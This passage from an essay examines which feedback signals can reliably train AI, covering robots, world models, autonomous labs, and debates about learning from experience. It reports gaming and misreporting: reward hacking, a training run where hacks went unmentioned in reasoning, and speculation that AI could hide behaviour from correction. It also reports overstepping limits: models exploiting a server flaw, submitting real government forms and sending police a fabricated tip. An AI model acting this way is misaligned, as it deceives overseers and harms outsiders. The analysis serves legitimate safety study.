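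RECAP is anchored in physical results, such as a folded shirt or a finished box, but people still judge them. This works well because they can see the whole result, unlike the simulated users who couldn't see that their booking had failed. However, their judgment covers only part of what matters. An espresso counts as a success if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake such as a spill, regardless of how it tastes.

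### Loops that improved and loops that got worse

The large survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collects mixed results from other robots that learned from their own attempts. VLAC, a system that uses a learned estimate of progress as its reward, raised success on four real tasks from about 30% to 90% within 200 attempts. But when Mirchandani and colleagues trained policies on robots' own attempts at seven tasks, two of them on real robots, the gains were modest and levelled off, and some policies got worse over two to four rounds.

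On two of those tasks, the researchers also collected new data from situations where the robot had failed. Human demonstrations from these situations helped more than demonstrations from random ones, but additional attempts by the robot had no comparable advantage. The robot could retry the situations where it had failed without finding a solution, much as self-play systems ran out of useful new problems.

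The type of reward also matters. In an experiment on folding crumpled garments, three rounds of training that rewarded progress through the stages of the task raised success from 4 of 12 attempts to 8. In a matched version that rewarded only complete success, the number fell from 4 to 2. Under that reward, an attempt that fails at the last fold earns the same as one that never picks up the garment. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but the difference between the two versions is large.

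Two policies can succeed equally often at a task and still produce training data of different value. In a test of a method called PLD, two specialist policies learned to pick up a cube with full success, and each then supplied 200 successful attempts to train a general policy. One of the resulting general policies succeeded in 30 of 30 trials and the other in only 16. The better data came from a specialist that had taken over partway through the general policy's own attempts, so it included recoveries from the awkward positions that policy tends to reach. The other specialist's data was just as correct but lacked these recoveries.

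Automatic judges would make practice cheaper, but they are still unreliable. On a benchmark of 2,197 real and simulated attempts, the best of 13 models that judge success from images had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. If it were equally accurate on both, it would accept 77% of successes and 23% of failures. By the selection odds rule, its approval would then multiply the odds of success by about 3.3, which is useful as long as the judge doesn't keep making the same mistakes.

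### Practising in a model of the world

Robots can also practise without moving. A *world model* predicts the result of an action, for example by generating the camera images that would follow. Developers either build one by hand, as a physics simulator, or train a network on recordings of robots. A policy can try thousands of actions inside it.

Training a policy inside a learned world model often works. Fine-tuning a policy on imagined successes from one such model, Ctrl-World, raised its success rate by 44.7 percentage points. But the policy can also learn to exploit the model's errors. Practice in another world model, PlayWorld, raised real-world success by 65 points on its best task, yet further training inside the model could lower it again. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall when optimizing against reward models.

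A world model can make more accurate predictions and still be a poor substitute for real training examples. DexTouch-WM improved a world model's predictions by training it on both human and robot data. On average, the model's rankings of policies also came closer to their rankings on real hardware. But when the researchers replaced 100 of 200 real training examples with synthetic ones from this model, the average real-world score fell for all three kinds of policy they tested.

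One reason is that learned world models are usually trained on skilled behaviour. Researchers found that models trained only on expert demonstrations either failed to follow unusual commands or generated impossible images. A policy that is still learning moves clumsily, and those movements are where it most needs good predictions.

Combining simulation with real interaction avoids some of these problems. A system called RoboHarn-Evo achieved a 41.7% success rate on real tasks using only knowledge acquired in simulation, and updates from real interaction raised this to 62.5%.

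Google DeepMind combined the two on a larger scale for Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the language model Gemini 4 Argon turned a recorded scene into thousands of simulated trials, and the developers added real demonstrations. The company then put the model into a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in this pilot. The head of the robot's manufacturer said that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved the models, and that they lost very little performance in the move to the factory.

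### How many trials fit in a day?

Developers put up with imperfect simulations because real trials are slow. Suppose a robot takes 200 seconds to fold a shirt, the time limit in RECAP's simpler laundry task, and a person takes 40 seconds to crumple the shirt and put it back. Suppose also that a simulator runs ten times faster than reality and resets instantly, that a software test takes two seconds, and that the developer has 1,000 processors to run either simulations or software tests.

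| Kind of trial | Time per trial | Trials running at once | Trials per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One real robot | 240 seconds | 1 | 360 |
| Four real robots | 240 seconds | 4 | 1,440 |
| Simulated robots | 20 seconds | 1,000 | 4,320,000 |
| Software tests | 2 seconds | 1,000 | 43,200,000 |

Under these assumptions, the real robot never breaks down and has someone to reset it all night, which favors it in the comparison. Even so, for every trial the robot runs, the simulator runs 12,000 and the software tests run 120,000.

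The difference matters most for small improvements. Suppose a new policy succeeds 92% of the time and the old one 90%. A developer would need to test each policy about 3,200 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. That would take one robot nearly 18 days and the simulator about two minutes. But if the simulated shirt is too stiff, more trials will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error caused by the stiffness.

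This suggests using real trials mainly to find out where the simulator is wrong. A developer might screen 10,000 small changes in simulation, test the best 20 on a real robot, and then correct the simulator wherever its results differ from the robot's. Only the real trials, a tiny share of the total, could expose a mistake built into the simulator.

### A language model runs experiments

Slow experiments can still produce a lot of data if many of them run side by side. In an automated laboratory, a language model can propose a batch of experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next batch. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies the speed of such cycles as the bottleneck in much of life science.

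OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used such a laboratory to make proteins more cheaply. Their method uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells, and its yield depends on the amounts of many ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the cycle in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 proposed 78 recipes for each plastic plate, and software checked that the machines could make them. The machines then prepared four tiny samples of each recipe and kept them warm, usually for 20 hours. The target protein glows green, so an instrument could measure how much each sample contained. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes about them, and designed the next plates.

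Six rounds over six months tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The best recipe made a gram of protein for $422, 40% less than the $698 published by an earlier team that had also set out to cut costs. It also produced 27% more protein per litre than the earlier recipe.

People helped GPT-5 do this. After the third round, they switched to a different piece of DNA and improved the bacterial extract. They also gave the model internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the earlier team's paper. Results jumped in the fourth round, but so much had changed that the jump can't be credited to any one change. But GPT-5 had suggested several of the earlier team's key ingredients before it saw their paper, so what it had learned from text was already good enough to choose sensible experiments.

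The experiments also showed that a fast physical measurement can be a misleading proxy. The tiny samples used in the fast test get less oxygen than larger containers do, so Smith and colleagues retested the leading recipes in small tubes. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny samples, while another produced 2.75 in tubes and 0.53 in the tiny samples. A developer relying only on the fast test would have ranked these two in the wrong order for anyone working with tubes.

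Real-world results revealed at least one plain mistake. GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong, so every recipe on one plate contained only two sugars, and the plate produced no protein.

### Better skills or better knowledge?

A robot that has practised folding shirts folds them better, but it may not have learned anything about cloth that would help it answer a question or make a bed. RECAP's main results come from policies trained separately for each task, so they don't show whether practice making espresso helps with laundry. According to Luo and colleagues, robot studies have firmly established that experience can improve behaviour, but fewer have shown that it makes later learning easier.

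RoboCat, a general robot policy, is one of those few. Its developers adapted it to a new task, had it collect its own data, and used that data to train the next general policy. In a study of six real tasks learned one after another, a policy that kept its earlier training learned some new tasks in fewer steps than one that started fresh, and never needed more.

The protein experiment produced something closer to scientific knowledge, but that knowledge was stored in files that GPT-5 read as data, and Smith and colleagues describe no retraining of the model. They also tested one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins. Six appeared clearly on a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive method detected nine. So the recipe was useful for some proteins besides the one GPT-5 had designed it for, though not all.

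Notes can also carry lessons between tasks, provided they are checked. In a simulated brick-insertion task, a language model planned successfully 53% of the time without a memory, but only 23% of the time when it could look up its raw past experience. Success rose to 76% when it stored only ideas about the objects that it had confirmed by testing. The raw records presumably mixed real regularities with coincidences, which the tests filtered out. In three cases in another simulated study, files that models had written while practising some tasks helped them succeed sooner at a different task.

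None of these experiments tests whether real trials improve a model's general knowledge. To find out, a developer could train one copy of a language model on the results of real experiments, a second on simulated versions of the same experiments, and a third on an equal amount of text. All three would then answer questions about materials and forces they had never practised with, including some on which popular writing is wrong. If the copy trained on real experiments did best on those, physical trials would have corrected its beliefs as well as improved its skills.

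## What must a feedback signal be like to anchor learning?

Some signals from tests, users and robots improved the models that learned from them, but others ruined theirs, so contact with the world is not enough by itself. The best-known argument for training AI mainly on such contact is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

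Silver and Sutton expect a model that only imitates people to inherit their mistakes. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. They think people moved beyond such ideas only by testing them, and that without similar tests even a sophisticated AI would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

### Rewards from consequences

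In their proposal, an AI agent learns from one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A health assistant might track someone's sleep and exercise for months, and recommend something that will help later even though it has no benefit today.

The agent's rewards come from the consequences of its actions. An expert who reads a cake recipe and rates it is only predicting how the cake will turn out, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Someone who eats the cake can report a consequence. Prejudgement limits what an agent can learn, because the agent gets no reward for a good idea that the expert fails to recognise.

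Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But a proof checker gives unusually good feedback. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* points out that reinforcement learning works least well on problems that have no clear right or wrong answer.

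Silver and Sutton would let users decide which outcomes an agent is rewarded for. A neural network would take in the agent's conversations with the user and measurements from the world, and combine them into a single reward. If the user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user then complained of exhaustion, the network could give sleep more weight. The agent would learn from the measurements all day, and occasional comments from the user would correct how they were weighted.

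Silver and Sutton's examples of measurable consequences vary greatly in quality, though. They include carbon dioxide levels and exam results, but also profit, sales and likes. Likes are similar to the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI blamed in part for GPT-4o's flattery. Another example is the strength of a material in a simulator, but the simulator can be wrong in the same way as the online shop's simulated payment company.

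### Gaming a measurement

Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will learn from experience, but thinks these rewards would be dangerous. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that a wearable tracker counts steps by detecting movement, so an agent could raise the count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for good Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into saying they are satisfied.

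Adjusting the mixture doesn't solve this. Byrnes imagines a system that chooses among combinations of 100 measurements, and argues that a clever way of choosing doesn't help if an agent can game every combination. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system that noticed people's distress would change course before doing serious damage, though he doesn't claim to have the answers. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* also concedes that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

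Developers already correct bad rewards by watching for strange behaviour, changing the reward and training again. Cursor fixed both of Composer's tricks this way. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for some time, until an AI can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide its behaviour. Today's results can't settle this prediction, since it concerns future systems. He also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would remove much of the incentive to scheme, but it would also give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

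His argument applies much more to a step counter than to a proof checker, because there are many ways to shake a step counter so that it records steps nobody took, but hardly any ways to get an invalid proof step past Lean's kernel.

Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025), in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*, take the opposite view and accept most gaming as success. They propose rewarding a model with a number that has no upper limit and that it can influence but not edit, such as the value of a trading account, the followers of a social media account or the amount of disk space it occupies. They consider buying followers legitimate, and say that "a richer model is smarter than a poorer one", whatever human tests show. In their disk-space design, one agent explores the computer, another plans how to take over more space, and a third writes the code. A program measures the space gained,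 and the successful attempts become training data.

Alhajir and colleagues hope that selecting data by such tests of reality will prevent model collapse, but they report no results showing that it does. Their proposal also shows why a signal's independence from the model is not enough. A model can't directly set its own follower count, but 10,000 bought followers are no evidence that its posts are true, or even popular. A trading account can grow by luck or fraud. Disk space is harder to misread, but a model trained on it learns only how to get disk space, and Alhajir and colleagues consider that version too ungovernable to sell.

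### What a single number leaves out

Another objection is that a reward discards most of what people learn from an event. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) gives the example of a failed software test. The failure shows that something is wrong, an error message may show where, and a colleague may explain why the approach was mistaken and what rule to follow instead. If all of this becomes a reward of 0, the model has to rediscover the explanation by trial and error.

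Finding one faulty line among 1,000 takes about ten pass-or-fail tests, even if each test rules out half of the remaining lines, while an error message can identify the line at once. In the online shop's case, a refund request would show that one repair had failed, but a sentence from the payment company's engineer explaining that repeated requests need a special key could correct the same mistake in every shop's code.

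The essay adds that people rarely learn from the world alone. A scientist's hypothesis, equipment and mathematics depend on other people's work, and an AI more intelligent than any person could still use reports of events it hadn't observed. This is right, and it weakens the case for replacing human language with rewards. But an explanation can be wrong in ways the person giving it doesn't notice. The engineer's sentence is worth learning from because someone can send the payment company two requests with the same key and see whether it charges twice.

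### Eight requirements

A feedback signal must meet several conditions to correct a model reliably. One is independence from the model. The model must not be able to tamper with the signal, for example by deleting a failing test, or persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer. The judge also should not have learned the same mistake as the model from a shared source, such as a tutorial.

The judgment also has to come from someone or something that observed the outcome, because a person's report is good evidence only about the consequences they could observe. In Silver and Sutton's example, someone who eats a cake knows whether it was tasty, but not what it did to their cholesterol.

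A judge that has seen the outcome may still accept too many failures, which weakens it under the selection odds rule. The failures it does accept should also differ from one another.

Coverage limits which mistakes a feedback signal can reveal. Coverage can shrink when a model stops trying alternatives, as it did for the students in Lille who built only balanced wheels.

The signal must also stay accurate on the outputs that training favours. Gao and colleagues' formula describes what happens when it doesn't.

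The number of outcomes matters because some errors are rare. A developer needs about 3,000 outcomes to have a 95% chance of seeing an error even once if it affects one output in 1,000. Learning to avoid the error takes more outcomes, unless the evidence comes with an explanation.

The evidence must also arrive while it is still useful. Cursor retrains Composer about every five hours, but a customer may take a month to dispute a double charge. By then, the company could have released 144 newer versions and would have to check whether the latest one still makes the mistake.

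Finally, somebody bears the harm of every mistake that the model learns from. Three double charges in 3,000 payments are a nuisance, but the shop can refund them. The same rate of deaths in surgery would be a disaster, even if the surgical robot learned a great deal from them.

### The errors that survive

A judge that looks good at first can leave a model with errors that further training won't remove. Suppose a model writes code repairs, of which 40% are correct, 50% are visibly wrong and 10% are invisibly wrong. The visibly wrong repairs crash or clearly don't fix the problem, so users keep only 3% of them. The invisibly wrong repairs, like the one that relied on order numbers, look the same as correct ones, so users keep 90% of each.

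Out of 1,000 repairs, users keep 360 correct ones, 15 visibly wrong ones and 90 invisibly wrong ones. If the next model reproduces that mixture, about 77% of its repairs are correct, 3% visibly wrong and 19% invisibly wrong. After another round, the mixture is almost exactly 80% correct and 20% invisibly wrong, and it stays there in later rounds. Correct repairs and invisibly wrong ones are then both twice as common as they were at the start.

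In the first round, users accept 90% of the correct repairs and 17.5% of the wrong ones, so their approval multiplies the odds that a repair is correct by about 5.1. In the second round, they accept 78% of the wrong ones, and the factor falls to about 1.2. By the third, it is almost exactly 1. The factor falls because training has removed the errors users could recognise, so they accept more of the remaining wrong repairs even though they are as careful as before.

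Now suppose that the invisibly wrong repairs please users slightly more than correct ones, perhaps because they are simpler, and that users keep all of them. Each round then multiplies the odds of an invisible error by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The results from the 80–20 starting mixture are as follows.

| Further rounds | Correct | Invisibly wrong | Repairs that users keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 92% |
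| 10 | 58% | 42% | 94% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% | 97% |

A company that tracked only the share of repairs users kept would see steady improvement. With one round every five hours, wrong repairs would outnumber correct ones after about three days, well before most customers had read a bank statement.

Real training is slower and messier than this example, which assumes that each new model reproduces exactly what users kept, that acceptance rates never change, and that repairs fall neatly into three classes. The example also ignores generalisation. Practice on correct repairs might teach the model enough about payments to avoid some invisible errors, or the model might discover new ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a framework that aims to measure such pressures in real training runs. It covers both why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning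 and which pressures are responsible.

### When shortcuts go quiet

Google observed something similar by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, the terms that models use when they discuss reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; main figures quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

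The share of hacks that the model carried out but left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Because the penalty applied to what the model wrote, describing a shortcut honestly reduced its reward more than leaving it out, and more hacks became undetectable from the reasoning.

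This was one small run, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models. But it shows that an informative signal can lose its value once a developer starts training on it.

### Learning on other people's websites

Trial and error by a model can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and much less serious than that of the security incidents it had disclosed earlier that year.

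Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run its own commands and finished the calculation. A reward that checked only the result would have counted this as a success. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by mistake.

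Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while working through sample tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. For those 72 days, the developer received no signal about the real-world consequence of the model's action.

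These incidents happened during tests and internal use, so they don't show what live training would do. But The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions. A model trained on the live web with such a reward would get better at working around them. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and has moved some public tests offline. This protects outsiders, but the tests miss whatever the offline copies leave out.

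### How the signals compare

The table rates seven signals against the eight requirements. The ratings are rough, and they assume that the model can't edit the records.

| Signal | Independent of the model | Saw the outcome | Few failures accepted | Coverage | Resists optimisation | Volume | Delay | Harm from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes, for the formal statement | Almost none | Formal statements only | Very well | Very high | Usually short | None |
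| Software tests | Yes, unless they share its assumptions | Only in the tested cases | Varies widely | The cases someone wrote | Moderately | Very high | Seconds | Almost none |
| User ratings | Partly, since the model can persuade people | Often not | No | Broad | Badly | Low | Minutes | Users bear it |
| Retained edits | Mostly | Partly | Only if users notice failures | Work that users can edit | Moderately | High | Minutes to hours | Users bear it |
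| Business results | Mostly | Yes, mixed with other causes | Hard to tell | Broad but crude | Moderately | Low | Weeks to months | Customers bear it |
| Robot sensors | Yes | Yes, for what they detect | Depends on who interprets them | The physical tasks tried | Moderately | Low | Seconds to minutes | Damage or injury |
| Laboratory assays | Yes | Yes, for the sample tested | Few, with good controls | One measured property | Fairly well | Moderate | Hours to days | Low if contained |

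A feedback signal's strength on one property can't always make up for its weakness on another. Collecting more thumbs-ups, for example, won't correct a falsehood that people approve of. Low volume is easier to work around. A laboratory that can run only 50 good tests a week can't train a large model on them, but it can use them to check whether a faster judge is accurate.

### Combining signals

The simplest way to combine two signals is to add their scores, which allows a good score on one to make up for a bad score on the other. Suppose a repair gets 1 for passing the tests and up to 1 more for the user's rating. A broken repair with a perfect rating then earns as much as a working repair that the user rates 0. If the scores are multiplied instead, the broken repair gets 0 whatever its rating. Multiplying is safer when the tests are reliable, although tests that are too strict would also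 reject good work.

Two checks can be much more reliable than one if they make different mistakes. If approval by the tests and approval by an expert each triple the odds that a repair is correct, and their errors are independent, approval by both multiplies the odds by nine. If each accepts 90% of correct repairs, requiring both still keeps 81% of them, a modest loss. But if the tests were written on the assumption that payment companies discard repeated order numbers, and the expert shares that assumption, the expert won't catch the repairs that the tests get wrong because of it.

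A slow signal can correct a fast one even if it is used to check only some of the outputs. In the earlier example, users keep 90% of correct repairs and all the invisibly wrong ones. Suppose that someone compares a random share q of the kept repairs with bank records and throws out every wrong one they find. Each round then multiplies the odds of an invisible error by (1 − q)/0.9, so these errors become rarer if q is above 10%. With 20% of repairs checked, they fall from 20% of the total to 7% after ten rounds and 2% after twenty. The checks must be random, since a model that could tell which repairs would be checked could learn to avoid errors only in those.

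It is even better to use what the slow check reveals to improve the fast judge. Once the bank records expose the mistake about order numbers, a programmer can write a test for it. If the test cuts the acceptance rate of repairs with this mistake from 90% to 3%, their share falls from 20% to less than 1% in a single round. The tests can now catch the mistake thousands of times a day.

Developers can also keep a signal out of training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's policy on the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Google avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal, but uses their alerts to find and fix flaws in its training environments. Fixing these flaws removes the opportunity to cheat without rewarding a model for hiding its intentions.

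A signal that developers hold back from training can still become less reliable with repeated use. If they keep changing the training until an alarm stops, the model may still have the problem, and Byrnes fears they would congratulate themselves on solving it. If a check misses 5% of bad models and the misses are independent, a developer who trains 20 bad versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. It makes sense to use a held-back check sparingly, and to find out why a version failed before training another.

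*Experience Is More Than Reward* asks which signal should take priority when two conflict, a question that Silver and Sutton leave open. The answer depends largely on whether the conflict is about goals or facts. The shop's owner should decide whether losing a sale is better than charging someone twice, and the reward should follow her wishes on that. But the bank records are the right evidence for whether a customer paid twice, even if the owner is delighted with the repair.

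## Is wide deployment necessary, and can its lessons accumulate?

The bank records that exposed the double charges exist only because a real shop used the repair. If most of the evidence a model needs comes only from real use, AI companies can make their models broadly capable only by deploying them across the economy. But many people in the field expect that models, which already do part of the work of AI research, will eventually do all of it, and that each generation could then build a better successor. In that case, a company might end up with a system that outperforms people at almost everything but has hardly been deployed.

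### Work that nobody wrote down

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that such a system would only appear to make progress. Its scores on the company's own tests would rise, but the improvement would not carry over to work outside the company.

Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they practise and at little else. A model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to doing a lawyer's job. Companies now add many skills by building practice environments for reinforcement learning. Mechanize, a firm that makes them, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. Reed doubts that a long series of such fixes will produce general ability. The later humanoid tests only partly support him, because some skill carried over from text and code to steering a robot, though not to loading a washing machine.

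Reed also argues that models have nothing to practise on for most jobs. Programmers leave their work online, because code is text. Other people mostly leave descriptions of their work and advice about it, and training on those is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He adds that a model that needs fewer examples would still learn nothing if it had none. This overstates the shortage, because commentary does contain some information about chess, and GPT-5 used what it had read to propose several good ingredients for making proteins.

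Reed also doubts that simulated practice can fill the gap. He argues that a laboratory can't tell whether a skill learned in simulation carries over to the real task unless it can observe that task, and he cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code changes that pass the tests. His more original argument, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what people will buy, and at what price, becomes a fact only when they face the choice. Suppose the online shop's owner wonders whether customers would accept a slower checkout in return for a guarantee against double charges. Nobody has made them that offer, so no company has the data, and the customers may not know the answer themselves.

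This is the strongest part of his argument. It shows that somebody has to try the offer on real customers, which might take one shop a few weeks, but it doesn't support his broader conclusion that AI has to work in thousands of shops first. A person opening a new business lacks the same information and learns from a modest number of sales. How widely a company must deploy its models therefore depends on how much the models can learn from each trial.

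### Inventing a better learner

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers such objections by distinguishing three kinds of data shortage. A developer short of *quantity* needs more examples like those it has, one short of *quality* needs better examples of the same skills, and one short of *coverage* needs examples of skills missing from its data. For the shop's model, more payment repairs would add quantity, repairs by a payments expert would add quality, and a record of how the payment company handles a repeated request would add coverage.

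Reed's argument is mainly about coverage. Forethought accepts that a model developed in a data centre would at first lack most real-world skills, but it expects AI researchers there to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Such an algorithm could then learn the missing skills quickly.

The reply depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. The AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Today's language models use the transformer, a type of network that engineers designed for text but that also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning mostly for hunting and gathering, but people now use that ability for string theory.

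AI research is also a real task that a laboratory can practise on in-house. If a model proposes a change to a training method, the company can train a network with it and measure the result. Forethought therefore sees no serious shortage of data while AI improves itself. With better software, a model needs less data to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

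Forethought does expect delays from the other two shortages. Today's models learned existing AI methods from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. When a model invents a method, no such material exists, and a few write-ups won't be enough, because current models need to see an idea in many contexts. Forethought calls this problem a paradigm tax. As for quality, developers can now pay experts to demonstrate a skill, but only up to the level of the best person. Beyond that level, AI has to produce its own better examples, for instance by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easy to check.

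Forethought argues that these delays won't prevent progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the shortage of human data makes each take 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still faster than the last. But this assumes that the slowdown stays constant. If it doubled at each step, from 1.5 times as long to 3 and then 6, every improvement would take 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. A constant slowdown is plausible where a program can check the results, but less plausible where people have to judge them, because fewer people can tell whether the work is right as it gets better. Forethought also concedes that a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration if the best new algorithms work only in ever larger training runs.

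A learning algorithm invented this way might not work outside the laboratory, and Reed asks how a laboratory could even compare two such algorithms without a varied set of real problems. Forethought proposes developing them on coding and mathematics, then testing them on a few real-world tasks and on unfamiliar digital ones, such as an online game, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. This is a good answer for tasks that return a result quickly.

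In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel explains why other tasks are harder. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in identical copies of the code. They can't all try the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would block them, and nobody can rerun an election to see which speech changed the result. Patel says that a good practice task has to be checkable and also "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times from the same starting point. An algorithm chosen for its success on grindable tasks might be no better than people at learning from slow, confusing ones. The long history of bloodletting shows that people are not very good at this.

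In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also doubted that a model without a child's basic ability to learn could discover an algorithm that had eluded people for most of a century. The length of that search is weaker evidence now, because models have since settled mathematical problems that had been open for longer. For those problems, though, a proof checker could confirm a correct solution.

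Even a very efficient learner needs something to learn from. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. But no person's recording would show both an action and a consequence that takes five months to appear. The recordings would also mostly show what competent people do, and robots trained only on skilled demonstrations had trouble once they drifted off course. For a job that only one person in a company does, an AI would have to learn by shadowing that person.

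Reed mentions in a footnote that AI companies could build factories and fit the workers with cameras, and he counts that as contact with the real economy. So both sides expect real-world evidence to be necessary, but they disagree about whether gathering it would be the main work of building broadly capable AI or a short last stage. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software breakthrough. That is plausible for work whose results show up within weeks, but hard to believe for developing drugs or running a large company.

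### What agents can do in an AI laboratory

The best available test of Forethought's starting point is how well AI does AI research now. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

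Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rate of 29% for building training and evaluation environments. That low rate matters because a laboratory that wants to teach its models new skills without deploying them needs many such environments.

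OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its staff give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large. For example, if agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and the share of monitoring goes from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. The rise could also understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

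People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers said people came up with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Some who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. High-level planning was still rare among the tasks researchers gave to agents between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Researchers told OpenAI that its agents lack "research taste", though one had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

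Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of that taste. They define it as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they tested everything except the choice of problem. Their eight tasks were open-ended problems in AI research. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared models with the best human attempt at each. A model that reached the same score with half as much computing for experiments counted as having twice the taste. Between 2023 and December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, which would make it 16 times higher after a year, but the yearly increase could be anywhere from about 5 times to over 130 times.

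This supports one of Forethought's premises. Models are quickly getting better at learning from experiments, at least where each experiment runs on a computer and returns a score. The evidence doesn't show that they can choose worthwhile problems, and it doesn't cover nursing, selling or negotiating. It also doesn't contradict Reed, who makes an exception for coding because an AI company can be its own customer there. To decide between Forethought and Reed, someone would need to test whether a learning method invented by AI can master an unfamiliar job from as few real examples as a new employee needs, and nobody has published such a test.

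### A thousand copies at work

If deployment is necessary, what models learn from it has to last. But in most products, a model's parameters stay fixed after release, and the model loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia.

Patel explained why he considers this a serious limit in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad at first and become good after he has rewritten a few paragraphs himself, but in the next session he has to start over. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and then passing written notes to the next beginner, who won't play well on the first try however good the notes are.

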